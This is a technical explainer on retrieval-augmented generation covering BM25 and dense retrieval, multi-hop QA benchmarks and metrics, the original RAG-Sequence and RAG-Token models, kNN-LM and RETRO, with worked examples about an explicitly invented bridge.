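# Retrieval-augmented generation: from one retrieval before the answer to retrieval interleaved with reasoning

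## What retrieval adds to a language model, and how the results are measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model consult documents stored outside the model while it writes an answer. A search component takes a query, finds short pieces of text that match it, and adds them to the text the model reads. A team at Facebook named the technique in 2020, with a system that searched Wikipedia once for each question. Many newer systems search several times before they answer. Companies have since built RAG into search engines, support chatbots and tools that answer questions from internal files.

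Researchers distinguish two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the knowledge stored in a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Non-parametric memory, or the index, is a searchable store of documents outside the model. Whole documents are usually too long to be useful, so index builders split them into passages, often of about 100 words. The retriever takes a query and returns the best-matching passages. The reader is the language model that writes the answer from the question and those passages. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) also describes an optional re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate passage together and reorders the candidates before they go to the reader.

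### Why the weights are not enough

A language model's weights stop changing when training ends, so a model that finished training in March contains no information about the result of an election in June. Its developer would have to train it further to add the result. With retrieval, whoever maintains the index can add the result as a new document, and Oche and colleagues point out that the model does not need retraining.

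The other problem is hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation is statistical. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. A language model can be used to classify statements by counting a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones. They then use Alan Turing's estimate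 that the share of observations appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much has not appeared at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model that has only been through pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual scoring rewards guessing, since a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues counter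 that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The two sides may disagree only because they count abstentions differently.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, measured how well models answer factual questions from their weights alone. They put 2,104 questions to 15 models from that year without any search tool. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models had probably seen the facts in training. Gemini 3 Pro got 76% right, Claude 4.5 Opus 31% and Grok 4 Fast 16%. The team deliberately made the test hard by keeping only questions that five open-weight models had all missed, so the scores are a poor guide to accuracy on everyday queries.

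With retrieval, a model can answer a question about a rare fact it did not learn in training. A single passage containing the fact is enough, provided the retriever finds it and the reader uses it. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess over an admission of ignorance when a search returns nothing useful. It also does little for mistakes not caused by missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

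### Two ways to find a passage

A retriever scores the passages in the index against the query and returns the highest few. The older kind of retriever scores word overlap. Its standard formula is BM25 (for "best matching"), which came out of the Okapi search system at City University, London:

BM25(q, p) = sum over the words t in q of IDF(t) × f(t, p) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, p) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |p| / avg)]

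Here f(t, p) is the number of times word t occurs in passage p, |p| is the length of the passage, and avg is the average passage length. IDF(t) gives rarer words more weight and equals ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1], where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops adding to the score, and b controls how strongly the score penalizes long passages. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives typical values of 1.5 for k₁ and 0.75 for b. With k₁ at 1.5, in a passage of average length, a second occurrence of a word raises its contribution by 43%, and further repetitions can never raise it above 2.5 times the contribution of a single occurrence.

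Take the question "Who designed the Halden bridge?" (the bridge is invented) and an index of three passages, each eight words long.

| Passage | BM25 score | Dense vector | Dot product with query (0.9, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ida Moll drew the plans for Halden crossing | 0.47 | (0.8, 0.7) | 1.00 |
| B. Engineers designed a steel bridge at Orme Point | 1.45 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.85 |
| C. The Halden bridge club plays cards every Tuesday | 0.94 | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.41 |

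This example omits "who" and "the" from the query. Because the passages are equally long and none repeats a query word, the long fraction equals 1, and each shared word adds only its rarity weight. "Designed" occurs in one passage and weighs ln(2.5/1.5 + 1) = 0.98. "Halden" and "bridge" occur in two passages each and weigh ln(1.5/2.5 + 1) = 0.47. Passage B therefore ranks first. Passage A, the only one with the answer, ranks last because it has "drew the plans" where the query has "designed".

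A dense retriever compares vectors instead of words. One neural network turns every passage into a list of numbers in advance, and another turns the query into a list of the same length. A passage's score is the dot product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. In the example, the first number is high for texts about building things and the second for texts about Halden, so passage A scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.00 and ranks first. Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.

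*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) made this work with vectors of 768 numbers and 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words. Its retriever, DPR, learns from pairs of questions and answering passages. Training minimises −log[e^s⁺ / (e^s⁺ + Σ e^s⁻)], where s⁺ is the question's score with the right passage and each s⁻ is its score with a wrong one. Most of the wrong passages require no search, because in a batch of 128 questions each question's right passage serves as a wrong one for the other 127. The team then added one passage per question that BM25 ranked high but that lacked the answer. This raised the share of development questions with an answer among the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%.

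On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions with DPR and 59.1% with BM25. Better retrieval also led to better answers, with 41.5% exactly right using DPR and 32.6% using BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, at 68.8% to 63.2% for the top 20, probably because the question writers could see the passage and reused its words. Dense retrieval also handles rare names poorly. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, DPR returned a passage about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl, while BM25 found the right one. Ranking passages by a weighted sum of both scores worked better than either method alone on SQuAD but slightly worse than DPR on Natural Questions. The dense index took more than 17 hours to build, against about 30 minutes for BM25.

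### Questions that need more than one lookup

"Who designed the Halden bridge?" is a single-hop question because one passage answers it. "In which country was the designer of the Halden bridge born?" is a multi-hop question because it needs two or more facts, and one must be known before the next can be looked up. Passage A gives the designer's name, Ida Moll, but her birthplace is in another passage, perhaps one that reads "Ida Moll was born in Aarhus, Denmark" and never mentions Halden or a bridge. A retriever that receives only the original question will probably return passages about bridges and miss the one about Moll.

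A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its answer, such as "Ida Moll designed the Halden bridge. Moll was born in Aarhus. Aarhus is in Denmark. So the answer is Denmark." The first step contains the name needed for the second search. Interleaved retrieval can use that name because it searches again between reasoning steps.

A language model with access to a search tool can still get most questions in a test wrong. Cheng and colleagues made two-hop questions by replacing a name with a description, such as "John Lennon" with "Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of the questions correctly without search and 38% with it.

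### The datasets and the scores

Six public datasets recur throughout the literature.

- Natural Questions: queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles.
- TriviaQA: trivia questions with answers, collected from the Web.
- FEVER: short factual claims, for which a system decides whether Wikipedia supports them, refutes them or does not settle them.
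- HotpotQA: 113,000 questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article.
- 2WikiMultihopQA: 192,606 questions of two to four hops, some of which require combining relations (a father's father is a paternal grandfather).
- MuSiQue: about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, assembled from single-hop questions.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) also marks the sentences that support each answer. According to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), about 80% of its questions require finding an intermediate name, as the Halden question does, and 20% are comparisons. A comparison such as "Which of these two bridges is longer?" needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, and a single search can in principle fetch both. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) distinguishes between HotpotQA's two settings. In the "fullwiki" setting, the system must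 find its own articles. In the "distractor" setting, it receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary sentences. The other eight are distractors, which look relevant but do not help answer the question.

Models could answer many early multi-hop questions without connecting the facts. To prevent this, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* by joining single-hop questions so that each step depends on the one before. *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which requires first finding the place of death. A model that handles only one hop scores 30 points lower in F1 on MuSiQue than on the earlier datasets. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates models on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions, with the paragraphs supplied. These scores measure reading but not retrieval, so they are not directly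 comparable with scores from systems that had to search.

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after simple clean-up, such as ignoring capitals and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Denmark" and a system answers "Aarhus, Denmark", EM is 0. Half of the answer's words are in the reference (precision 0.5) and all of the reference's words are in the answer (recall 1), so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. The answer "not Denmark" also scores 0.67, so F1 is a crude measure of correctness.

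A retriever's recall is the share of the passages needed for an answer that it returns. A search that finds the passage about Ida Moll's bridge but not the biography has a recall of 0.5. The DPR figures above are top-k accuracy, a looser measure under which a search succeeds if any of the k returned passages contains the answer. This can overstate a retriever's performance on a multi-hop question, since a passage may mention Denmark for an unrelated reason.

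EM has the flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticise: it scores a wrong answer the same as an honest "I don't know". The no-search test in the FACTS suite illustrates the effect. OpenAI's o3 had higher plain accuracy than GPT-5, 57.0% to 55.7%, but it declined to answer only 1.9% of questions, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was right more often, 64.3% to 58.2%.

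### True, supported and dependable

Factuality is whether a statement is true, and faithfulness is whether the passages given to the model support it. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) lists the two as separate attributes of a RAG system.

Suppose the index contains a 2015 guidebook page stating that the Halden bridge is open to cars, but the council closed it to cars in 2022. The answer "Yes, you can drive across" is faithful to the source but false. A newer document would fix this error, but a better reader would not. If the model ignores the guidebook and answers from its weights that the bridge is closed to cars, the answer is true but unfaithful, and a user who checks the source will find that it contradicts the answer.

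A model that does well on faithfulness won't necessarily do well on factuality, or vice versa. Cheng and colleagues tested faithfulness by asking for long answers based only on a supplied document, and factuality with questions that call for web search. o3 scored 36.2% on faithfulness and 74.8% on factuality, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and 60.0%.

A system is reliable if it does equally well across kinds of question and repeated runs, without stalling, looping or stopping too early. An average can hide large differences, since a system that gets 60% of questions right overall may get 80% of single-hop questions right but only 40% of multi-hop ones. A system that searches repeatedly can also fail in ways that a single search cannot, such as by sending the same useless query five times.

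### Four points of comparison

Designs that join retrieval to generation differ in how they answer four questions.

1. When does the system retrieve? It may search once before writing anything, at regular intervals, after each step of reasoning, or only when the model seems unsure.
2. What does it use as the query? The simplest choice is the user's question. Others are a sentence of the model's reasoning, a follow-up question that the model writes, or a query that a program assembles.
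3. How do the passages reach the model? Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish three routes: joining the passages to the question as input text, feeding them into the model's internal layers, and using them to adjust the model's predictions at the output.
4. What decides when to stop? It can be a fixed number of searches, a rule in a program, or the model's own judgement that it has enough to answer.

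## Retrieving once with the question: the original RAG model

The original RAG model searches once, with the user's question as the query, and then writes its answer from a fixed number of passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, presented it as a single method for any task in which a model reads text and writes text, and applied it to question answering, fact checking and writing quiz clues. According to Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, "RAG" now more often means any system that retrieves first and generates second, including systems that simply paste passages into the prompt of an existing model.

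### The systems it built on

Earlier question-answering systems had already joined a trained retriever to a reader, but their readers copied answers word for word from a passage. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) introduced ORQA, the first system to learn retrieval and reading together from questions and answers alone, without labels showing which passages held the answers.

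Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, extended joint training to pretraining. Their model receives a sentence with a gap, such as "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", retrieves Wikipedia passages and predicts the missing word. Training then raises the retriever's score for any passage that made the right word more likely. Training also changes the network that encodes the passages, so the stored vectors go out of date, and a second program rebuilt the whole index about every 500 training steps. When the index was rebuilt 30 times less often, accuracy on development questions from Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. On the test questions, REALM scored an EM of 40.4, against 33.3 for ORQA.

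Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR, the dense retriever described above, separately from its reader and scored 41.5. When they trained the two jointly, as ORQA does, they scored only 39.8, so in 2020 it was not clear that joint training was worth the extra effort. RAG starts from DPR's trained retriever and then tunes it together with a reader that writes its own answers.

### From question to answer

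The model answers a question in four steps.

1. A query encoder turns the question into a vector. It is a version of BERT, Google's 2018 model for reading text, and has 110 million parameters.
2. A search program returns the k passages with the highest dot products from an index of 21 million, cut from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
3. The reader takes the question joined to one passage at a time. For each passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
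4. The system averages these probabilities over the passages and writes the answer.

The reader is BART-large, a Facebook model with 406 million parameters, pretrained to restore corrupted text. Its weights are the parametric memory. The index holds about 15 billion numbers and needs about 100 GB of CPU memory, or 36 GB when compressed.

The averaging in step 4 needs a weight for each passage. Call the question x, a passage z and the answer y. The retriever's weight for a passage is

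p(z|x) = e^score(z) / (sum of e^score over the k retrieved passages)

If two passages score 1.4 and 1.0, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The system cannot determine which passage is right, so Lewis and colleagues treat the passage as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects the outcome. The probability of an answer is a weighted average over the passages it might have come from.

### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

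There are two ways to take that average. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole answer:

p(y|x) ≈ sum over z of p(z|x) × [product over i of p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

RAG-Token lets each token come from a different passage:

p(y|x) ≈ product over i of [sum over z of p(z|x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written. The only difference is the order of adding and multiplying, which affects the result. Suppose two passages have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and there are two questions about the invented Halden bridge. The answer to the first is "Ida Moll", and passage 1 contains both words. The answer to the second, about the bridge's materials, is "steel granite", with "steel" in passage 1 and "granite" in passage 2. Assume BART gives a token a probability of 0.9 when the passage contains it and 0.1 when it does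 not.

| Answer | Token probabilities, passage 1 | Token probabilities, passage 2 | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida Moll | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| steel granite | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

For "Ida Moll", RAG-Sequence multiplies the token probabilities within each passage and then averages over the passages, which gives 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.4 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.49. RAG-Token averages over the passages at each token and then multiplies. Each token gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the product is 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34. For "steel granite", RAG-Sequence gives 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.09, because neither passage supports the whole answer. RAG-Token gives 0.58 for "steel" and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42 for "granite", for a product of 0.24.

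RAG-Token can generate its answer in the ordinary way, one token at a time, from the averaged probabilities. RAG-Sequence needs the probability of a complete answer under every passage, so it drafts candidate answers from each passage separately, then scores each candidate under the passages that did not produce it. This is practical for short answers but slow for long ones, so for longer texts the team used a shortcut that counts the missing probabilities as zero.

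The formulas can also show which passage a token probably came from. In the example, passage 1 accounts for 0.54 of the 0.58 probability of "steel", or 93%. Lewis and colleagues did this calculation for a quiz clue about Hemingway that RAG-Token wrote from five passages. One passage dominated at the word "Sun" in *The Sun Also Rises*, and another at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, the passage probabilities evened out. The passages had steered BART towards facts already stored in its parameters, which were enough to finish the titles. When the team gave plain BART the words "The Sun", it completed the title without any passage.

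Zamani and Bendersky (2024) object in *Stochastic RAG* that feeding passages to the reader one by one is far from usual practice, since most RAG systems read several at once. In the original model, BART never reads two passages together, so it cannot compare them. In RAG-Token, the only link between passages is that a word taken from one becomes part of the text BART reads alongside the next. Fusion-in-Decoder, introduced later in 2020, removed this restriction by letting the part of the model that writes the answer draw on all the passages at once.

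### Training the retriever from answers alone

The training data consists of question-answer pairs, with no labels for which passage to retrieve. Training minimizes −log p(y|x) for each pair, which makes the correct answer more probable. The gradient of this loss updates both BART and the retriever, which is what "end-to-end" training means here.

Guu and colleagues work out the effect on the retriever. Each training step changes a passage's score in proportion to

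r(z) = [p(y|x, z) / p(y|x) − 1] × p(z|x)

p(y|x, z) is the probability of the right answer given passage z, and p(y|x) is the weighted average of that probability over all the passages. A passage's retrieval score rises if its probability is above the average and falls if it is below. The same result holds for RAG-Sequence, which has the same form as REALM's formula. For "Ida Moll", passage 1 gets (0.81/0.49 − 1) × 0.6 = +0.39 and passage 2 gets (0.01/0.49 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.39. The retriever learns to favour passage 1 without needing a label that marks it as the better passage.

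This signal reaches only the passages that the retriever returned, 5 or 10 per question during training. If none of them helps, the reader may learn to ignore passages, and the retriever then has nothing to learn from. Starting from DPR reduces this risk, but it also means that RAG benefited indirectly from labelled passages, since DPR was trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. In early trials on story writing, the retriever collapsed and returned the same passages for every input, BART learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happened because stories have a less explicit need for facts, or because long outputs give the retriever a weaker signal.

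Training adjusts the query encoder and BART but leaves the passage encoder and the index frozen. Question vectors can therefore move towards the passage vectors, which stay fixed. Lewis and colleagues did not find it necessary to rebuild the index regularly, as REALM does, to get good results. Cao and colleagues later found that re-encoding 24 million Wikipedia passages took six hours on four graphics processors, so rebuilding every 100 steps would have added 1,200 hours to a training run of 20,000 steps. On a dialogue dataset with only 68,000 passages, a rebuild took under two minutes, and rebuilding raised the share of questions for which RAG ranked the right passage first from 39.0% to 47.8%.

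### Accuracy on questions

On the Natural Questions test set, RAG-Sequence had an EM of 44.5 and RAG-Token 44.1, against 41.5 for DPR with its copying reader. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that answered from its weights alone ("closed-book"), scored 34.5. RAG has 626 million parameters, of which training adjusted 516 million. The closest T5 model in size, with 770 million, scored 28.9. On the standard TriviaQA test, however, RAG-Sequence scored 56.8, below the 57.9 of DPR's system.

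The team measured how much the retriever contributed by training versions with DPR's retriever frozen and versions that searched with BM25. The table gives development-set scores for RAG-Sequence. RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token are identical on FEVER because the output is a single label.

| Retriever | Natural Questions (EM) | TriviaQA (EM) | FEVER, three labels (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, tuned with BART | 44.0 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
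| DPR, frozen | 41.2 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| BM25 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 75.1 |

On Natural Questions, joint tuning added 2.8 points to RAG-Sequence and 5.7 to RAG-Token, which is clearer support for joint training than the DPR team had found. Using a dense retriever instead of BM25 made a much larger difference, about 12 points for RAG-Sequence. BM25 scored higher on FEVER, probably because FEVER's claims contain many names.

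Part of RAG's score on Natural Questions comes from memorized questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that about a third of the test questions have a near-duplicate in the training set. A program that repeats the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7% on the whole test. RAG correctly answered 70.7% of the near-duplicates, 34.9% of the questions where only the answer had appeared in training, and 24.8% of those where neither had. On this last group, DPR scored 19.3%, and a version of T5-11B with extra pretraining on names and dates scored 9.4%. T5-11B is much larger than RAG but answers without retrieval, and RAG's advantage over it was widest on these new questions.

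A reader that generates its answer can be right even when the passages don't contain the answer. On the Natural Questions questions where no retrieved passage contained it, RAG was right 11.8% of the time, while a reader that copies its answer from the passages would have scored zero. These correct answers improve factuality but not faithfulness to the passages. Some may rest on clues in the passages and others on BART's weights, perhaps on memorized training questions.

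### Factuality compared with BART

To test whether retrieval made the writing more factual, Lewis and colleagues had models write clues in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Given an answer, such as "The World Cup", the model must write a precise factual statement that points to it. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues, one from RAG-Token and one from BART trained on the same task without retrieval. The evaluators did not know which model wrote which clue, and the team encouraged them to look facts up online.

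| Judgement on factuality | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| RAG better | 42.7% |
| BART better | 7.1% |
| Both good | 11.7% |
| Both poor | 17.7% |
| No majority | 20.8% |

Evaluators preferred RAG's clue six times as often as BART's, but they found both clues poor in more than a sixth of the pairs. For Washington, BART falsely wrote that the state has the most counties in the US, while one RAG model wrote that it is the only state named after a president.

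Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, measured absolute hallucination rates on a different task, conversation. They judged 100 chatbot replies per model on topics absent from the training conversations, and counted a reply as a hallucination if any of it was false. BART hallucinated in 68.2% of replies, RAG-Token in 17.0% and RAG-Sequence in 9.6%. The judges came from the lab that built the systems, but the gap is too large for bias to explain much of it. However, judges found only 71.2% of RAG-Sequence's replies engaging, against 85.5% of BART's.

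The difference between the two RAG models is consistent with their formulas, because RAG-Token can join a first name from one passage to a surname from another even if neither passage supports the result. Shuster and colleagues also found that giving RAG-Token 25 passages instead of 5 raised its hallucination rate to 21.5%, even though standard automatic scores improved.

### Replacing the index

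Because the facts are stored partly in an index of plain text, a person can read them, correct them or replace them all at once. Lewis and colleagues tested replacement with 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the model questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" and had it search a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other, without changing its trained weights.

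| Index | Correct for the 2016 office-holder | Correct for the 2018 office-holder |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The answers changed with the index, whereas a model that answered mostly from its weights would have given much the same names in both rows. Swapping the documents therefore updated the system without retraining. The low figures probably reflect answers that matched the index but were false, like the one from the old guidebook page.

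The experiment is small, and its questions are easy to look up because each names an office directly, yet about 30% of the answers were wrong even with the matching index. Guu and colleagues had run a similar test on REALM, with less clear results. After they replaced a 2018 Wikipedia with a 2020 one, the model correctly filled in "Lawrence" as the surname of the Jennifer who founded Excellent Cadaver, a production company whose Wikipedia page was created in 2019. But it filled in "Thatcher" as the prime minister of the United Kingdom with both versions. A fact that occurs often enough in training can override the retrieved text.

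### One query and no second look

RAG retrieves passages once, before BART starts generating the answer. If those passages are poor, BART cannot retrieve others, and it cannot use information from one passage to form a new query. Retrieving more passages helps a little. On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence kept improving as the number of passages rose and used 50 at test time, while RAG-Token peaked at 10. But all the passages still come from the same query, so multi-hop questions, such as the one about the birthplace of the Halden bridge's designer, remain a problem.

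*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) measured how often RAG's correct answers came with the right evidence pages. KILT is a set of eleven datasets that share one copy of Wikipedia, with the evidence pages marked for each question. Its stricter version of EM counts a correct answer only if the system also ranked all the evidence pages at the top of its search results. On Natural Questions, RAG scored 44.4 under plain EM and 32.7 under the strict version, so about three-quarters of its correct answers came with the right page in first place. On HotpotQA, where every question needs two pages, it scored 27.0 and 3.2, so only about one correct answer in eight came with both pages on top.

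The strict score is somewhat harsh, since BART may have used a lower-ranked page or another page with the same fact. But BART without retrieval got 15.4% of the HotpotQA questions right, so many of RAG's correct answers there probably depended little on the evidence. The strict score is more informative for a user who wants to check an answer.

Later systems did much better with the same single search. Zamani and Bendersky report that by February 2024 their best model, which uses a 3-billion-parameter reader that reads several passages together, had strict scores of 31.1 on HotpotQA and 53.0 on Natural Questions. A single search still suits HotpotQA's comparison questions better than those that depend on an intermediate name.

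## Building retrieval into pre-training: RETRO and Atlas

BART, the reader in the original RAG model, was pretrained without retrieval and first received retrieved passages during fine-tuning, the later training on a specific task. RETRO (2021) and Atlas (2022) also retrieve during pretraining, so they learn to use retrieved text on general writing before they are used to answer questions. This approach was designed to keep facts in the index instead of the weights, so that a small model could match the performance of one many times its size.

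### A lookup for every word: kNN-LM

RETRO grew out of a simpler design that needs no extra training. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, attached a search to a finished language model and called the result kNN-LM, after the k nearest neighbours it looks up. They ran the model over a text collection and stored one entry per token, consisting of a vector for the preceding context and the token itself. When the model is about to write a token, the system finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one. It gives the tokens that followed them a probability, with closer contexts counting for more, and mixes this with the model's own prediction:

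p(y|x) = λ × p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y|x)

The best value of λ in the main test was 0.25. Suppose the text so far is "The designer of the Halden bridge was Ida", and the model gives "Moll" a probability of 0.1 as the next word. If the stored contexts give it 0.8, its probability in the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the stored text was the model's own training text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, and adding a store of books reduced it to 20.47 without further training. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports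 that combining two of the model's internal representations recovers 55% of kNN-LM's gain without retrieval.

Lower perplexity did not lead to better writing. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) compared texts that a small GPT-2 model wrote with and without the lookup. Three professional editors and teachers preferred the texts without it 51% of the time. The overlap between the names in the generated text and those in the real continuation, a rough indicator of factuality, did not improve either. The lookup improved the prediction of only 42% of test tokens, but it improved some of those so much that overall perplexity fell. It can make the other predictions worse. For example, if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and none of the stored contexts contains that token, the formula lowers the probability to 0.45.

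### RETRO searches after every 64 tokens

kNN-LM stores a vector for every token, which takes 15 terabytes for Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to 215 gigabytes by storing one vector per chunk of 64 tokens. This allowed its model, RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), to search 1.75 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. RETRO writes one chunk at a time and uses each chunk to retrieve text that helps it write the next.

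1. The model writes a chunk of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words.
2. BERT turns the chunk into a vector, and a search program finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors. These are the chunk's neighbours.
3. The program fetches each neighbour together with its continuation, the 64 tokens that came next in the original document.
4. A small encoder turns the fetched text into vectors.
5. The model writes the next chunk while drawing on those vectors, and the cycle repeats.

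The continuation matters because a neighbour resembles what the model has just written and may add little to it. For example, if a chunk ends by naming Ida Moll as the designer of the Halden bridge, its neighbour may be a passage from a local history that gives the same fact. The sentences after that passage, perhaps on Moll's birth in Aarhus, are more useful for writing the next chunk.

In step 5, each token being written takes a weighted average of the fetched tokens, an operation known as cross-attention:

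CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

Here h is the vector for the token being written, each row of Y is the vector for one fetched token, and K, Q and V are learned matrices. The softmax turns the match between h and each fetched token into weights that add up to 1. Borgeaud and colleagues call their version chunked cross-attention because the tokens in a chunk attend only to the text fetched for the previous chunk. Text fetched for earlier chunks still influences the output indirectly, through the model's ordinary attention to what it has already written.

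BERT stays frozen, so the vectors in the index (the keys) never go out of date, and RETRO avoids the regular rebuilding that REALM needed. Freezing BERT also let the team find every training chunk's neighbours in advance. They excluded neighbours from the same document, since otherwise the model could have copied the text it was supposed to predict.

RETRO normally searches again after every chunk of text, so it runs 32 searches for a text of 2,048 tokens, one for each chunk. It can be mistaken for a system that retrieves only once because its question-answering test used a single set of passages. RETRO searches on a fixed schedule, whether or not the next chunk requires a fact, while later systems search when the model seems uncertain. Its query is always the last chunk, so it finds text that resembles that chunk, which may not contain the fact required for the next sentence.

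The schedule also makes RETRO a poor fit for multi-hop questions with short answers. Asked where the Halden bridge's designer was born, RETRO would finish an answer such as "Denmark" long before its next search, and the text before the answer wouldn't contain Moll's name.

### What RETRO gained

The largest RETRO model, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text better than either Jurassic-1 (178 billion) or Gopher (280 billion) on a majority of the test sets in the Pile, a varied collection of English text. Borgeaud and colleagues described its performance as comparable to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 with 25 times fewer parameters. Retrieval did not help on mathematics problems or on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, probably because the neighbours were of little use. The gain over a model of the same size without retrieval stayed about constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

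Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned RETRO on the question-answering dataset Natural Questions, giving it the top 20 passages that DPR found for each question. RETRO's exact-match score was 45.5, compared with 30.4 for the same-sized model without retrieval. RETRO scored one point above the original RAG model but well below Fusion-in-Decoder, which scored 51.4 with about a tenth of RETRO's parameters. Giving RETRO more than 20 passages did not help. The team suspected that it relied too little on the output of the encoder, which processes the passages.

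An existing model can also gain retrieval through "RETRO-fitting", which freezes its weights and trains only the new encoder and cross-attention layers. These layers make up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. Training them took 3% as many sequences as pretraining, and the result performed nearly as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch.

### Test text in the database

A retrieval database built from much of the web may contain the text on which researchers test the model, a problem called test-set leakage. It affects any model trained on web text, but it inflates a retrieval model's scores more, because the model can copy the leaked text directly.

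On Wikitext-103, the model without retrieval had a perplexity of 22.96. RETRO had 18.97 when it searched Wikipedia and 3.92 when it searched the full database. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the 3.92 partly to leakage, since partial overlaps remained after they removed training documents that closely matched a test document.

To estimate how much leakage contributed to RETRO's gains, the team found the ten closest database entries for each test chunk and measured the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They then scored the models only on chunks whose longest shared run was within a given limit. RETRO still did better than the model without retrieval on chunks that shared no more than 8 consecutive tokens with the database. It also did better on Wikipedia articles that people added or heavily edited after the team collected the database. The team concluded that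 leakage explains "only a modest fraction" of the gains and that RETRO can both copy retrieved text and generalize from it.

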